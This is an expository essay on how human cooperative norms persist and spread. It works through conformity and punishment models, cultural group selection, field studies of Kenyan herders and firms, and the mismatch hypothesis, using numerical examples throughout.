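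Other evidence fits better with the idea that people's preferences have changed. In the traffic-light experiments, more than half of the players waited even though they had been told plainly in the instructions that waiting cost money. They had no strategic reason from everyday life to wait, unless they were following a general habit of obeying rules. But if a habit can be that general and persist after people are told it loses them money, it differs little from wanting to follow a norm.

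Norms might both shape what people want and select equilibria. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (Mengesha, Sun and Roy, 2026) models a norm as a shared view of which game people are playing. For example, farmers who share an irrigation channel might see its upkeep as a contest over costs or as a joint task that benefits them all if everyone helps. Simulated people choose between such games based on how they value the outcomes, and they make errors and may dislike risk or losses.

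In the model, populations with the same material payoffs settled on cooperative or competitive games depending on how their members felt about risk and loss. Strong aversion to risk could trap them in games where one person's gain is mostly another's loss, and more precise reasoning made this worse. If this is right, telling people that cooperation would benefit them will do little while their lives remain risky, and making their lives safer could change the norm without any persuasion. The model has not been fitted to data from any real society, but it could be tested by checking whether people become less likely to see dealings with others as a contest when insurance or steadier incomes reach their community.

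## Models in which copying keeps a costly norm common

In the models of fair offers, people keep refusing low offers because refusing costs them almost nothing once such offers are rare. Contributing to a common fund costs the giver something every time, so a norm of contributing needs more support than a norm of refusing low offers.

### Conformity against cost

Let p be the share of a group that follows the norm, and suppose that people now and then meet someone and consider copying them. The share changes only when a follower meets a non-follower, which happens in proportion to p(1 − p). If people lean towards copying whoever earns more, and followers earn less, then

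change in p = −s × p(1 − p),

where s is how strongly the cost of the norm tilts copying against it. It combines the money that followers lose with the attention people pay to earnings, so an expensive norm can have a small s where neighbours cannot see one another's income. But the change is negative whatever the size of s. If s is 0.02, a norm that 90% of people follow is down to 10% after about 220 rounds of copying.

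Conformist transmission adds a pull towards the majority:

change in p = p(1 − p) × [D(2p − 1) − s].

Here D is the strength of conformity, and 2p − 1 is the lead of followers over non-followers. If D is 0.1 and the cost s is 0.02, the two forces balance at a lead of 20 points, when 60% follow the norm. Above 60% the norm spreads until everyone follows it, and below 60% it collapses. The tipping point is 1/2 + s/(2D), so doubling the cost to 0.04 raises it to 70%. Once s reaches D, the norm cannot last however common it is at first.

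Conforming may lead people to keep costly customs, but the anthropologists Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, argued that it benefits them on average, because popularity is often a clue to which behaviour works best. Someone who follows the majority when choosing food or a planting date will also pick up the local custom about common funds, since nothing marks it as a different kind of problem.

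Experiments have found little conformity in how much adults contribute, so it matters a great deal how weak the conformity can be.

### Punishing people who do not punish

Very weak conformity can be enough if people also punish, according to Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*. Their equation has the same two parts:

change in p = p(1 − p) × [(1 − α) × (scaled earnings gap) + α(2p − 1)].

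The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much people conform instead of copying high earners. Henrich and Boyd think it must be below one half, because otherwise useful new behaviors could not spread. They divide the earnings gap by the largest value it could take, so that it lies between −1 and 1.

Without punishment, contributing is at its greatest possible disadvantage, so the scaled gap is −1 and conformity outweighs this disadvantage only if α is above one half. Henrich and Boyd conclude that conformity alone is unlikely to maintain cooperation. That conclusion depends on the scaling, which sets the threshold at one half whether contributing costs a cent or a thousand dollars. In the simpler equation above, conformity alone can maintain a norm that costs little to follow.

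A model can also include punishment. Suppose a group has ten members and contributing costs each of them 5 dollars. Afterwards, each member can spend 1 dollar to take 3 dollars from anyone who did not contribute. Members who intend to contribute or punish fail to do so 2% of the time, because they forget or their car breaks down. If everyone else intends to punish, a defector saves 5 dollars but loses about 26, so it pays to contribute.

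The new temptation is to contribute but leave the punishing to others. It saves much less, because the only defections left are accidents. With ten people and a 2% error rate, punishers pay for 0.2 fines a round on average, or 20 cents. To outweigh this, α has to be only about

(error rate) × (cost of punishing) / (cost of being punished) = 0.02 × 1/3,

or 0.7%.

If conformity is weaker still, it can help to add a stage in which people punish those who failed to punish. They have to act only when one person defects by accident and another then accidentally fails to fine the defector. Each extra stage multiplies the payoff gap by the group size times the error rate, which is 0.2 here.

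| Behaviour that must stay common | What it costs per round | Conformity (α) needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing, when nobody punishes | $4.90 | 50% |
| Punishing defectors | 20 cents | 0.7% |
| Punishing those who did not punish defectors | 4 cents | 0.13% |
| Punishing those who did not punish *them* | 0.8 cents | 0.03% |

However weak conformity is, a finite number of stages is therefore enough to make the cost of punishing at the last stage so small that conformity outweighs it. Once punishment is stable at the last stage, copying high earners is enough to sustain it at the stage before, because people who fail to punish there lose money. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, back to the contribution itself.

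The table suggests that the higher stages of punishment are rarely necessary, since the first stage is enough at an α of 1%. This makes the model easier to believe, because people seem unlikely to punish those who fail to punish those who fail to punish. Henrich and Boyd say that earlier models with an endless series of such stages look like a mathematical trick.

The later stages also help less in large groups. The calculation assumes that the error rate is below one divided by the group size. In a group of 100 with 2% errors, somebody defects by accident in 87% of rounds, so each extra stage hardly reduces the cost.

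Fines don't have to cover the whole gain from defecting. If expected fines come to 80% of what a defector saves, an α of about 17% makes up the difference. Henrich and Boyd suggest that this might be why Americans pay more tax than fear of penalties would explain, and why people vote and queue.

In all these calculations, contributing and punishing are common from the start. A group where nobody does either is just as stable, and Henrich and Boyd say that their model does not explain why groups end up cooperating.

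### When defectors become rare

A model that Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson published in 2003 uses the same logic without conformity and with only one stage of punishment. Let x be the share of a group who contribute but do not punish, and y the share who do both. The rest defect. Contributing costs c, and the fund returns b(x + y) to everyone. Earnings are then:

- contributors: b(x + y) − c
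- defectors: b(x + y) − f × y
- punishers: b(x + y) − c − k(1 − x − y)

where f is what a defector would lose if everyone punished, and k is what punishing would cost if everyone else defected.

Suppose c and k are both 0.2 and f is 0.8. Without punishers, a contributor earns 0.2 less than a defector, however many others contribute. A punisher's disadvantage relative to a contributor shrinks as defection becomes rarer, from 0.1 when half the group defects to 0.004 when 2% do.

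Even with a gap of only 0.004, copying high earners would slowly replace punishers with people who only contribute, and once fewer than a quarter of the group punished, defecting would again earn more than contributing. Something must counteract this. Boyd and his co-workers used competition between groups, but weak conformity would also work. If these earnings gaps are used as s in the first equation, with D at 0.1, punishing persists above a tipping point of 52%. Contributing without punishment has an s of 0.2, twice D, so it cannot persist.

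It is harder to explain how punishment starts. A lone punisher among defectors loses nearly the full k and changes nobody's behaviour. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, pointed out that real people often punish free-riders together, while models had assumed that each punisher acts alone. In their model, each punisher loses less as more join in, and people can decide to punish only if enough others will. A few willing punishers therefore lose little in a group where too few others will join them, and punishment can spread even when it is rare.

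Some models need neither conformity nor competition between groups. *When Punishment Pays* shows that punishing can be self-interested when the same people play repeatedly. In the game where each player starts with 20 dollars and every dollar contributed returns 50 cents to each player, someone who spends 2 dollars to get a free-rider to contribute everything gains 10 dollars in the next round. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, likewise argue that modest punishment can produce a great deal of cooperation. These results make punishment among neighbours much less puzzling, but they explain punishment in one-shot games only if people carry the habit over from repeated ones.

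Hetzer and Sornette (2009), in *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment*, simulated groups of four over very long periods, starting with people who neither contributed nor punished. Those who ran out of money died, and newcomers took on the traits of survivors. Whenever something about their earnings displeased them, people randomly changed how much they punished. If they disliked giving at least as much as others and ending up no better off, punishment evolved to the level seen in laboratory experiments. This preference was sufficient in the simulation, but it was assumed from the start, so the model doesn't explain how people came to have it.

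### Absorbing norms wholesale

Internalisation can also keep a costly norm common, because people who want to follow a norm do not weigh its cost each time. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, Gintis (2003) asked how the capacity to internalise norms could survive natural selection when it leaves people open to norms that harm their own interests.

His answer, which he credits to Herbert Simon, is that most of what people absorb is good for them. Parents and teachers instil cleanliness, hard work and self-control along with honesty and generosity. Suppose that the capacity itself reduces a person's number of surviving children by 5%, a useful norm raises it by 30%, and a costly norm lowers it by 5%. Compared with someone who cannot absorb norms at all, a person who absorbs both norms has

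0.95 × 1.30 × 0.95 = 1.17

times as many children. Someone who absorbed only the useful norm would do better still, at 1.24, but a child cannot tell which lessons will pay.

This explains why the capacity lasts, but not why the costly norm does, since families without it still have more children. In Gintis's model, children learn from their parents, and some who did not pick up the norm at home acquire it from the rest of society, through school, ritual or gossip. Let s now be the share of children that the norm costs its followers, and g the share of unconverted children whom society converts when nearly everyone follows the norm. For each child born to a follower, a non-follower has 1/(1 − s) children, of whom a share 1 − g stay unconverted. The norm holds if

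(1 − g) / (1 − s) < 1,

which means that g must be larger than s. If s is 5% and g is 30%, the share of non-followers shrinks by about a quarter in each generation.

If people also copy high earners, the norm can disappear. Gintis adds this copying to the model and finds that the norm lasts only if the strength of the copying is below (g − s)/(1 − g), which is 0.36 with the numbers above and 0.14 if the norm costs 20%. He expects real copying to be too weak to remove norms unless they are very costly, because people absorb many beliefs and values together and can seriously question only a few. Players in public goods games gave less when they could see what successful players gave, but they saw earnings far more clearly than most people see their neighbours' incomes.

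The weaker part of the model is g, which represents society converting non-followers into followers. Conversion never goes the other way, so the model has a built-in bias towards the norm. Teaching other people's children is also usually altruistic, since the teacher gives something up to benefit strangers. Gintis admits this in a footnote and says he introduces such teaching early only to simplify the exposition. Someone who doubts that costly norms can last may equally doubt that costly teaching can.

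Gintis also combines internalisation with punishment. A norm of always cooperating might cost too much to last, while a norm of punishing shirkers costs little if shirkers are few. If cooperating costs 0.2, 5% of people shirk and 80% punish, the cost to each punisher is 0.05 × 0.2/0.8, or about 0.01. People who have internalised only the punishment norm can then keep selfish neighbours cooperating. Bowles and Gintis later made internalised norms central to their joint account of human cooperation.

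### Harmful norms are just as stable

The conditions for stability don't depend on the benefit of the common fund. Everyone in the group receives that benefit whether or not they contributed, so it cancels out of comparisons between members. A norm that wasted everyone's money would last just as well as a useful one if people conformed to it and punished those who refused.

Gintis accepts that in his own model, people who can internalise norms can absorb ones that harm the whole group, provided the cost is not too high. He mentions societies that prize wasteful displays of physical prowess. Gintis, Henrich and Boyd all give the usual reply, that groups with better norms outgrow the others or attract imitators.

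In these models, copying can keep a norm common whether or not it benefits the group, which helps explain why societies differ. The Orma gave far more than the Machiguenga in the public goods game, and a process that could settle only on the best norm would have trouble producing both results. But a theory that allows almost any custom to be stable rules out very little, so finding another odd custom provides almost no evidence about whether the theory is right.

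### Newcomers and the order of events

Newcomers can also end a norm that a group keeps by conformity. Suppose that in each round of copying, a share m of the group leaves and people who do not follow the norm replace them. With D at 0.1 and s at 0.02, the norm survives only if m is below 0.8%. Tripling the strength of conformity raises the limit to about 3.3%. Both limits are low for villages that regularly intermarry, unless newcomers adopt local ways quickly.

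The costly norm survives far more migration in Gintis's simulations. He set up 256 groups of 100 people, and about 5% of each group moved to a neighbouring group in every round. To make it harder for the norm to survive, he had migrants drop it when they moved. Groups that could absorb norms still drove out those that could not, unless more than 20% moved in each round. More than 85% of people ended up following the costly norm, and no group with a harmful version survived. But society converted newcomers fast, with an average g of at least 45% by the end. Whether migration destroys a norm depends mostly on the speed of conversion, which few researchers have measured in real communities.

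Punishers' payoff disadvantage also depends on whether newcomers learn the norm before they play. With the 2003 payoffs and a 2% error rate, punishers earn 0.004 less than contributors. If 5% of the group are newcomers who play before learning the norm, punishers have about 7% of the group to fine and earn 0.014 less. If the newcomers learn first, the gap stays at 0.004. Having newcomers play first therefore more than triples the disadvantage that conformity has to overcome, and either order could be realistic.

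Models also differ in whether people learn to contribute and to punish as one trait or as two. In the 2003 model, every punisher also contributes. In 2007, Laurent Lehmann and co-workers compared the two assumptions in a model where people moved only short distances. Punishers could spread even from very low numbers when the two behaviours always went together. When people could inherit one without the other, punishment was likely to spread among defectors only if it directly benefited the punisher. Henrich and Boyd treat each behaviour as a separate trait, but they avoid this difficulty by assuming that all of them are common at the start.

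### Do people punish one another outside the laboratory?

All these models of punishment assume that ordinary people engage in costly punishment. The philosopher Francesco Guala (2012) argued in *Reciprocity* that experiments show only that people have the urge to do so. He found no good evidence that costly punishment by individuals sustains economic cooperation in the small societies that anthropologists have described.

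People in such societies react to free-riders mostly with gossip, ridicule or avoidance. When asked what they do about a lazy or stingy person in camp, the Hadza usually say that they move away. Guala retells a story from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, whose portrait of the Ik was disputed by later fieldworkers. Cephu, an Mbuti hunter in central Africa, secretly placed his net in front of everyone else's. The others mocked him, told him he could leave if he thought he was too important to hunt as an equal, and took his meat. They acted together, so nobody ran much risk, and they ate the meat, so nothing was wasted. In an experiment, by contrast, a punisher pays alone and nobody receives the fine.

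Polly Wiessner's *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (2005) is the most systematic field record that Guala discusses. About 8% of the 171 punishment episodes she observed had bad consequences for the punishers, which she took as cautious support for costly punishment. Guala points out that she counted broken friendships and the loss of a group member as bad consequences. People came to blows in 2% of the episodes, without serious injury, and none of the episodes that went badly for punishers concerned sharing or economic free-riding.

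Larger communities have often paid people to punish rule-breakers. Between about 1200 and 1800, villages in the Trentino region of Italy adopted written charters to protect their common pastures. The charters provided for guards, who could fine offenders and keep a third of the money. The guards therefore had a reason to punish that didn't depend on conformity or a sense of justice.

In replies published with Guala's article, several researchers argued that punishment should be rare if it works. Simon Gächter cited an experiment in which groups of three played for 50 rounds. Without punishment, contributions fell from 9.5 tokens out of 20 to 3.7. With punishment, they averaged 17.6 in the second half of the game, when members used 5% of their chances to punish, down from 14% in the first half. In the group with the median level of cooperation, nobody punished anyone after round 18. Gintis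 and Ernst Fehr made a similar point about penalties for tax evasion, which the average American taxpayer never incurs but nobody considers pointless.

The models predict this, so the rarity of punishment alone is not evidence against them. But that does not answer the more damaging part of Guala's evidence, which concerns how people respond to actual free-riders. When the Mbuti and the Hadza faced a free-rider, they chose a response that demanded little of them. Gächter suggests asking people what they expect would happen if they broke a rule, which is a better way forward because researchers can measure expectations even where everyone complies.

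Henrich, replying with Maciej Chudek, conceded that models like the one he built with Boyd in 2001 do not match how small-scale societies keep their norms. They added that Henrich and his colleagues had also modelled reputation and coordinated punishment, and had found little or no costly punishment in their own games in the smallest communities.

The concession weakens the story more than the mathematics. If a sanction costs the punisher a few cents' worth of awkwardness instead of a dollar, the conformity needed to keep it common falls in proportion. If it costs nothing, or earns the punisher money, as a Trentino guard's share of the fine did, copying high earners would be enough to maintain it without conformity. People who pay to punish strangers in a one-shot game are harder to account for, because they act alone and get nothing back. To explain them, the models have to assume either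 that players bring a habit from a setting where punishing cost little, or that they have internalised a norm.

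## Competition between groups as a source of cooperative norms

Conformity and punishment can keep a wasteful custom common as easily as a useful one, so they don't explain why norms of sharing and contributing exist in so many societies. The usual explanation is cultural group selection, in which norms differ between groups and a norm spreads if the groups that hold it outlast other groups, absorb them or attract imitators from them. Charles Darwin argued similarly in *The Descent of Man* that a tribe whose members were always ready to help one another would defeat most other tribes.

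Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, give an example of two herding peoples. One forbids stealing livestock from anyone who follows the same rule, while the other forbids stealing only from relatives. The second people lose animals to one another, but a single herder cannot fix this by giving up theft, because the neighbours will keep stealing and may also disapprove. Both rules are stable, and the better one can replace the other only if people adopt it together, join the group that has it, or lose out to that group.

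### Three ways for a group's norm to spread

A group with better norms may have more surviving children, start new villages or win wars. Norms can spread this way, but slowly. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected ethnographers' reports of how often local groups in New Guinea disappeared, and found rates between about 2% and 31% per generation. When a group disappeared, its members seldom all died, and the losers usually scattered and went to live with relatives elsewhere. From these rates, the researchers estimated that a norm that helped groups would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

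A simplified calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose 1% of groups have a helpful norm and never break up, while 20% of the other groups break up each generation and are replaced by new groups founded by the surviving groups. The ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it then grows by a quarter per generation. For the norm to spread from 1% to 99% of groups, this ratio has to grow about 9,800-fold, which takes 41 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. If 31% of the other groups break up each generation, it takes about 620 years, and if 2% do, it takes more than 11,000. The Iban of Borneo changed how they treated outsiders within a few generations, which is too fast for conquest and extinction to have been the main cause.

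Imitation can work faster, because nobody has to die or move. In the public goods game, members of a group that gives everything earn twice as much as members of a group that gives nothing, so people in the poor group have a reason to copy the rich one. But if only one of them starts giving, that person ends up with 10 dollars instead of 20, while their neighbours have 30 each. The norm takes hold only if enough people copy it at about the same time to pass the tipping point, perhaps because a respected leader goes first. In the main defence of the theory, Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) add that outsiders find complicated institutions hard to copy because even members often don't fully understand how they work.

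People can also move between groups. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in 2006 in which 84 participants played a public goods game for 30 rounds. Before each round, every player chose between a community whose members could pay to punish or reward each other and one where they could not. About a third chose the community with sanctions at first. By the end, more than 90% were in it and contributed nearly everything they had, while contributions in the other community had fallen to almost nothing.

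Most players who moved to the community with sanctions immediately began to contribute more. This matters because a steady flow of newcomers can destroy a norm that a group maintains by conformity, unless they adopt it quickly. But players could move for free, and neither community could turn anyone away. Selfish players who expected to be punished for free-riding also had good reason to move, since they could earn more where everyone contributed, even after contributing themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will leave a failing institution for a better one, but weaker evidence that they adopt its values.

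### When a costly norm can spread

The routes so far work best for norms that are already stable within a group. Norms that always leave their followers worse off than their neighbours are harder to explain. The Price equation shows when such norms can spread anyway, by splitting the change in a trait's frequency into a part due to differences between groups and a part due to differences within them.

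Suppose each follower pays a cost c and a group in which everyone follows the norm gives each member a benefit b, with smaller benefits when fewer people follow it. Within any group, followers do worse than non-followers by c. Between groups, a group made up entirely of followers does better by b − c than a group with none. If V is the total variation in the trait and F is the share of it that lies between groups, then

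change in the trait = (b − c) × F × V − c × (1 − F) × V.

The norm spreads when this is positive, which means

(b − c) / c > (1 − F) / F.

The left side of the condition is the group's gain relative to the individual's cost. Beheim and Bell (2024) give the same condition in a simpler form, F > c/b, in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*.

For example, say 60% of the people in one village follow a norm and 40% do in another village of the same size. The average is 50%, so the total variation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each village is 0.1 away from the average, so the variation between them is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. F is 0.01/0.25, or 4%, and the group's gain has to be at least 24 times the individual's loss.

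This condition is hard to meet. In the public goods game, b is twice c, so F would have to be above one half, with almost everyone giving in some groups and almost no one giving in others.

In 2009, Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated F for neighbouring countries, using World Values Survey answers for culture and published data for genes. Khan puts their median values into the formula in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*. Handley and Mathew measured F for 49 norms among herders in northern Kenya, and the table also includes the thresholds that follow from their estimates.

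| What varied, and between whom | F | Group gain needed per unit of individual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Genes, neighbouring countries | 0.3% | 311.5 |
| Values and beliefs, neighbouring countries | 6.6% | 14.15 |
| Norms, clans and territorial sections of the same Kenyan people | 0.2% to 5.8% | 16 to 499 |
| Norms, different Kenyan peoples | 8.7% to 21.5% | 3.7 to 10.5 |

Genes differ so little between neighbouring groups because people who marry into another group pass their genes to their children there. Migrants can adopt the local customs, and their children often grow up with them. If these figures are typical of the past, competition between groups is therefore much more likely to have shaped culture than genes. The economist Samuel Bowles had argued that genes could have been enough, using an F of 7.6% for ancestral groups. That would lower the threshold for genes to about 12, as low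 as the one for culture. Bell and his co-workers doubted that neighbouring groups ever differed so much genetically, but conceded that modern countries may be a poor guide to the last ice age.

The cultural figures are averages over many questions, while the condition concerns the particular norm that is spreading. They also depend on how groups are defined. Among ethnic groups within the same country, only 1 to 2% of the variation in survey answers lies between groups, which would put the threshold between about 50 and 100. The Pahari Korwa dispute was partly about the same issue, since villages can differ from each other as well as societies. F also includes differences that would vanish if people swapped places. For example, if one village shares more only because its members live by whaling, and newcomers would share just as much without learning anything, conquest by that village would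 not spread a norm.

*Human evolutionary history and contemporary evolutionary theory provide insight* (2016), a commentary on the 2016 article by Richerson and colleagues, argues that they misapplied F. Another commentary points out that customs, like genes, may change gradually with distance, so that drawing a line between two "groups" creates a difference where there is no real boundary. There would then be fewer distinct groups to compete.

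The condition is also stricter than the theory needs. It assumes that following the norm puts a person at the same disadvantage however many others follow it. If a group punishes people who break the norm, following it may be no disadvantage overall, and the threshold disappears. Any advantage to the group is then enough in principle, provided the groups remain different for long enough. Most defenders of cultural group selection have this version in mind, in which competition between groups selects among equilibria and nobody has to make a lasting sacrifice.

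In other situations, a higher F can do harm. Beheim and Bell analysed games in which the best choice depends on how many others make it, and found that more variation between groups can help or hinder the spread of traits that benefit the group. Suppose a village does best when some people guard the herds and others grow food. If F is very high, some villages consist almost entirely of guards and others almost entirely of farmers, so none has the mix that works. We can therefore infer little from a large F without knowing what kind of game people are playing.

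### Herders in northern Kenya

If competition between culturally different groups shaped norms, people should feel more obliged to help those who are culturally similar to them than those who are not. Handley and Mathew tested this prediction among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who herd animals in the same dry region and compete for pasture and water. Men from these peoples also raid one another's cattle, and the raids sometimes cause many deaths.

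Researchers asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with each of 49 statements about how people should behave. Nearly all of them also heard 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing livestock, and said whether the main character had acted rightly. Some heard that the stranger was from the main character's own clan, others that the stranger was from another clan or ethnic group.

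As F rose from 5% to 15%, the predicted chance that someone endorsed the cooperative act fell by nearly half. Norms about raiding were the strongest predictor, which fits the theory, since groups compete most directly in raids. Geographic distance had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for F. They take this as evidence against the idea that people are simply kinder to those they are likely to meet again.

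However, distance and culture are hard to separate here because the correlation between them was 0.93. The comparison also has less variation than the sample size suggests, because everyone who judged a stranger from an unnamed neighbouring people got the same value of F, an average over all six pairs of peoples. The result is therefore close to a finding that people feel more obliged to help their own people than outsiders, which most theories of cooperation predict.

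The researchers measured cooperation separately for only one pair of peoples, because they asked some of the Rendille about the Samburu by name. The Rendille were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, despite being culturally closer to the other clan. Handley and Mathew explain that the Rendille are few and militarily weak and depend on good relations with the Samburu, and suggest that elders may have deliberately shaped the norm. This is plausible, but it means that a practical interest in an alliance mattered more than cultural similarity in the clearest test available.

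Handley and Mathew's best argument against self-interest as the general explanation is based on how deadly raiding is. In one Turkana area, raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace, yet the norms still encourage raids on other peoples while forbidding them against nearly a million fellow Turkana. If people simply adopted the norms that served them best, they argue, the Turkana would have extended the ban to other peoples. But if the Turkana stopped raiding and their neighbours did not, the Turkana would lose cattle and get nothing back, so self-interested people could also fail to end raiding.

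The study also measured what people approve of, not what they do, at a single point in time. It did not record any group growing, shrinking or copying another because of its norms. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, a 2026 review, cites the Kenyan result as support for the theory. It also notes that neighbouring groups of bonobos can have different prey preferences and still tolerate each other, so cultural difference need not make groups hostile.

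### Firms under pressure

Modern firms compete and fail far more often than villages do, so Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele studied firms in 2018 to test whether competition makes people more trusting. Trust was higher among people whose firms faced more competition. It rose in American states where competition increased, and among workers who moved to more competitive industries. In a laboratory experiment, people placed in groups that faced more competition also became more trusting than those in groups that faced less. Handley and Mathew call the study the most direct support for cultural group selection so far.

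The laboratory part rules out the explanation that trusting people simply choose competitive industries. But it also raises a question about what caused the effect, because no group dies out and is replaced by a better one during an experiment. The players adjusted their own attitudes when their group had a rival. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* distinguishes groups that grow faster, groups that others copy and groups that fight over resources, and says that only fighting should make people behave differently when a rival is present.

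Competition between firms can raise trust among colleagues in two ways at once. Workers may cooperate more because their jobs are at risk, and firms with bad relations between colleagues may go bankrupt more often. Only the second is selection between groups. A study could separate the two by following the same firms over time and measuring how much of the rise in trust comes from changes within surviving firms and how much from the closure of others.

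### Repeated dealings and group competition together

The main rival to the group-competition theory is the mismatch hypothesis, which attributes cooperation to a long history of repeated dealings. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated both explanations and found that neither reliably produced cooperation alone.

The simulated people lived in 40 groups of 24 and played in pairs. One player could give away any part of an endowment, and the other received double that amount. The second player could then do the same in return. A strategy consisted of an opening gift and a rule for answering the partner's last gift. Some rules escalated, so that players gave back more than they had received, and others de-escalated. "Ambiguous" rules answered a small gift with a larger one and a large gift with a smaller one.

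When pairs played many times, escalating rules often spread at first, and nearly everyone gave everything. A simplified example shows why this did not last. Let each player's endowment be 1 unit a round. Suppose most people give back 60% of their money after receiving nothing, and everything after receiving everything. Two of them end up earning 2 units each per round. Now a newcomer gives back 30% after receiving nothing and 80% after receiving everything. Against the forgiving majority, the newcomer settles at gifts of 0.75 and receives gifts of 0.9, and so earns

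1 − 0.75 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.05.

That is more than 2, so the ambiguous rule spreads. A stricter majority that gave back only 20% after receiving nothing would limit the newcomer to 1.8. But forgiving and strict players behave identically while everyone is generous, so the population can drift towards the forgiving kind. Ambiguous players then spread, de-escalating players replace them, and cooperation collapses.

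Earlier models of repeated dealings often missed this because they left out ambiguous rules. Efferson and colleagues argue that there is no good reason to exclude these rules, since they require players to remember only the partner's last move.

Competition between groups alone also did little to produce cooperation. It worked only when few people moved between groups, the richer group nearly always won, and people migrated before they played, so that the gains from cooperation stayed in the group that made them. People who moved after playing took their gains with them, possibly to rival groups.

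In the model, repeated dealings and competition between groups together often produced far more cooperation than the sum of what each produced alone. Repeated dealings allow cooperative groups to arise, and competition removes groups where cooperation has begun to decay before the decay spreads everywhere. This worked under many conditions, though not all, even when two thirds of each group moved every generation. Only 4 to 7% of the total variation was between groups. The median figure for cultural variation between neighbouring countries is 6.6%, so the model does not need unusual differences between groups.

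In the combined model, people evolved to escalate with members of their own group and de-escalate with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues looked for the same pattern among the Ngenika and Perepka of Papua New Guinea, who live about 30 km apart and remember no hostilities between them. Each player had 5 kina, about half a good day's wage, and knew only their partner's group. First movers gave more to partners from their own group. Second movers gave back more than they had received when the partner was from their own group, and less when the partner was from the other group.

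Favouring one's own group is common and fits many theories, but only the joint model fits this combination well. The evidence comes from just 143 people in two groups, though. The strategies in the simulations could also be either genetic or cultural. If they are genetic, the result supports the idea that humans have long been ready to cooperate within groups, but it does much less to explain why the Orma gave more than the Machiguenga. Efferson and colleagues expect that cultural transmission would strengthen the effect by making groups more different from each other, but they did not model it.

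### What the critics dispute

Few people deny that groups compete or that some norms help groups. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups certainly compete, but doubts that their norms depend on conformity or a readiness to punish norm-breakers to stay stable. In his view, people evaluate their institutions and reshape them to suit themselves. According to cultural group selection theory, they instead adopt whatever their group does.

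The Rendille's friendship with the Samburu looks like an example of people designing norms that benefit them, and so do the written charters that villages in Trentino used to protect their pastures. Design and competition between groups may both be part of the explanation, since villagers may write rules in their own interest, and the villages that write good ones may then prosper and be copied by others. If useful norms come mainly from design, groups with no rivals should develop them about as often as groups with many. If competition matters more, isolated groups should keep more customs that harm them.

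Qirko (2021), in *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, adds that norms appear to change quickly, and that even brief exposure to a new norm affects how people play. This is a serious objection, because selection between groups needs differences that last for generations. The habits that students acquired in 50 rounds of play support it. Richerson and colleagues had already pointed to customs that do last. Across 277 African societies, family and kinship customs followed language groups closely, as they would if parents had passed them on for many generations. In the Tupi language family of South America, customs in several areas of life usually changed fewer than five times in 10,000 years.

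These findings suggest that quick changes in the laboratory can coexist with slow changes in the rules of marriage and kinship. As Richerson and colleagues acknowledge, the findings don't show that the lasting customs spread because they helped groups. Many of the peoples whose languages spread widely were farmers who replaced hunter-gatherers, and they may have succeeded because they grew more food, regardless of their norms of cooperation.

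Qirko proposes that strangers are rarely as anonymous as theorists assume. Every society gives people statuses and roles, such as age groups, warrior societies and occupations, and marks them with clothing, titles or ways of speaking. A traveller who hands a suitcase to an unfamiliar hotel porter still knows a good deal about how porters behave and what happens to those who steal. People can therefore judge whether cooperating will benefit them, so their cooperation need not come from inherited altruism or from misjudging the situation.

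Qirko's account explains a lot of everyday trust between strangers, and it may explain why larger societies can function without much sacrifice by their members. It explains less about one-shot anonymous games. Knowing more about a partner may help a player guess what the partner will do, but a player in a dictator game who wants only money should give nothing, whether the partner is a doctor or a thief. Qirko can reply that players respond to what little they know, for example that the partner comes from the same village, as they would outside the game. But then they are applying an everyday rule where it no longer benefits them, and his account was meant to explain cooperation without assuming this kind of error.

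Richerson and colleagues conclude that if culturally transmitted rules organise human cooperation, no existing alternative to cultural group selection is clearly a complete explanation. They also say they cannot yet measure how much cultural group selection contributes to human cooperation compared with kinship, reciprocity and other processes.

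## The rival view that evolved instincts misfire in one-shot games

According to the mismatch hypothesis, the ancestors of modern humans lived in small bands and dealt with the same few companions for decades, so reciprocity led natural selection to favour a disposition to be generous to almost anyone. On this view, the disposition still operates when an experimenter pairs two strangers who will never meet again, much as people still fear snakes more than cars. Raihani and Bshary (2015) review the debate in *Why humans might help strangers* and give the usual objection that people do notice the difference, since they cooperate less when nobody can see them or when a relationship is about to end. If people can recognise that they will not meet someone again, it is unclear why they would not act on that knowledge.

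### Two unequal mistakes

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argue in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* that nobody can be certain a meeting is the last. Helping someone who never returns wastes one favour, but refusing someone who does return can forfeit years of useful exchange.

Suppose that in each round a player can pay 1 unit to give a partner 3. The partner plays tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the player's last move. Over ten rounds, a player who always cooperates earns 10 × (3 − 1) = 20. One who always defects collects 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore worth 17 more if the meeting repeats and 1 less if it does not. If q is the chance of repetition, cooperating pays when

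17q > 1 − q,

that is, when q is above 1 in 18, or 5.6%. Some partners defect whatever happens, and cooperating with them costs 1 either way. If only half of all partners play tit for tat, the chance of repetition has to be above 1 in 9.

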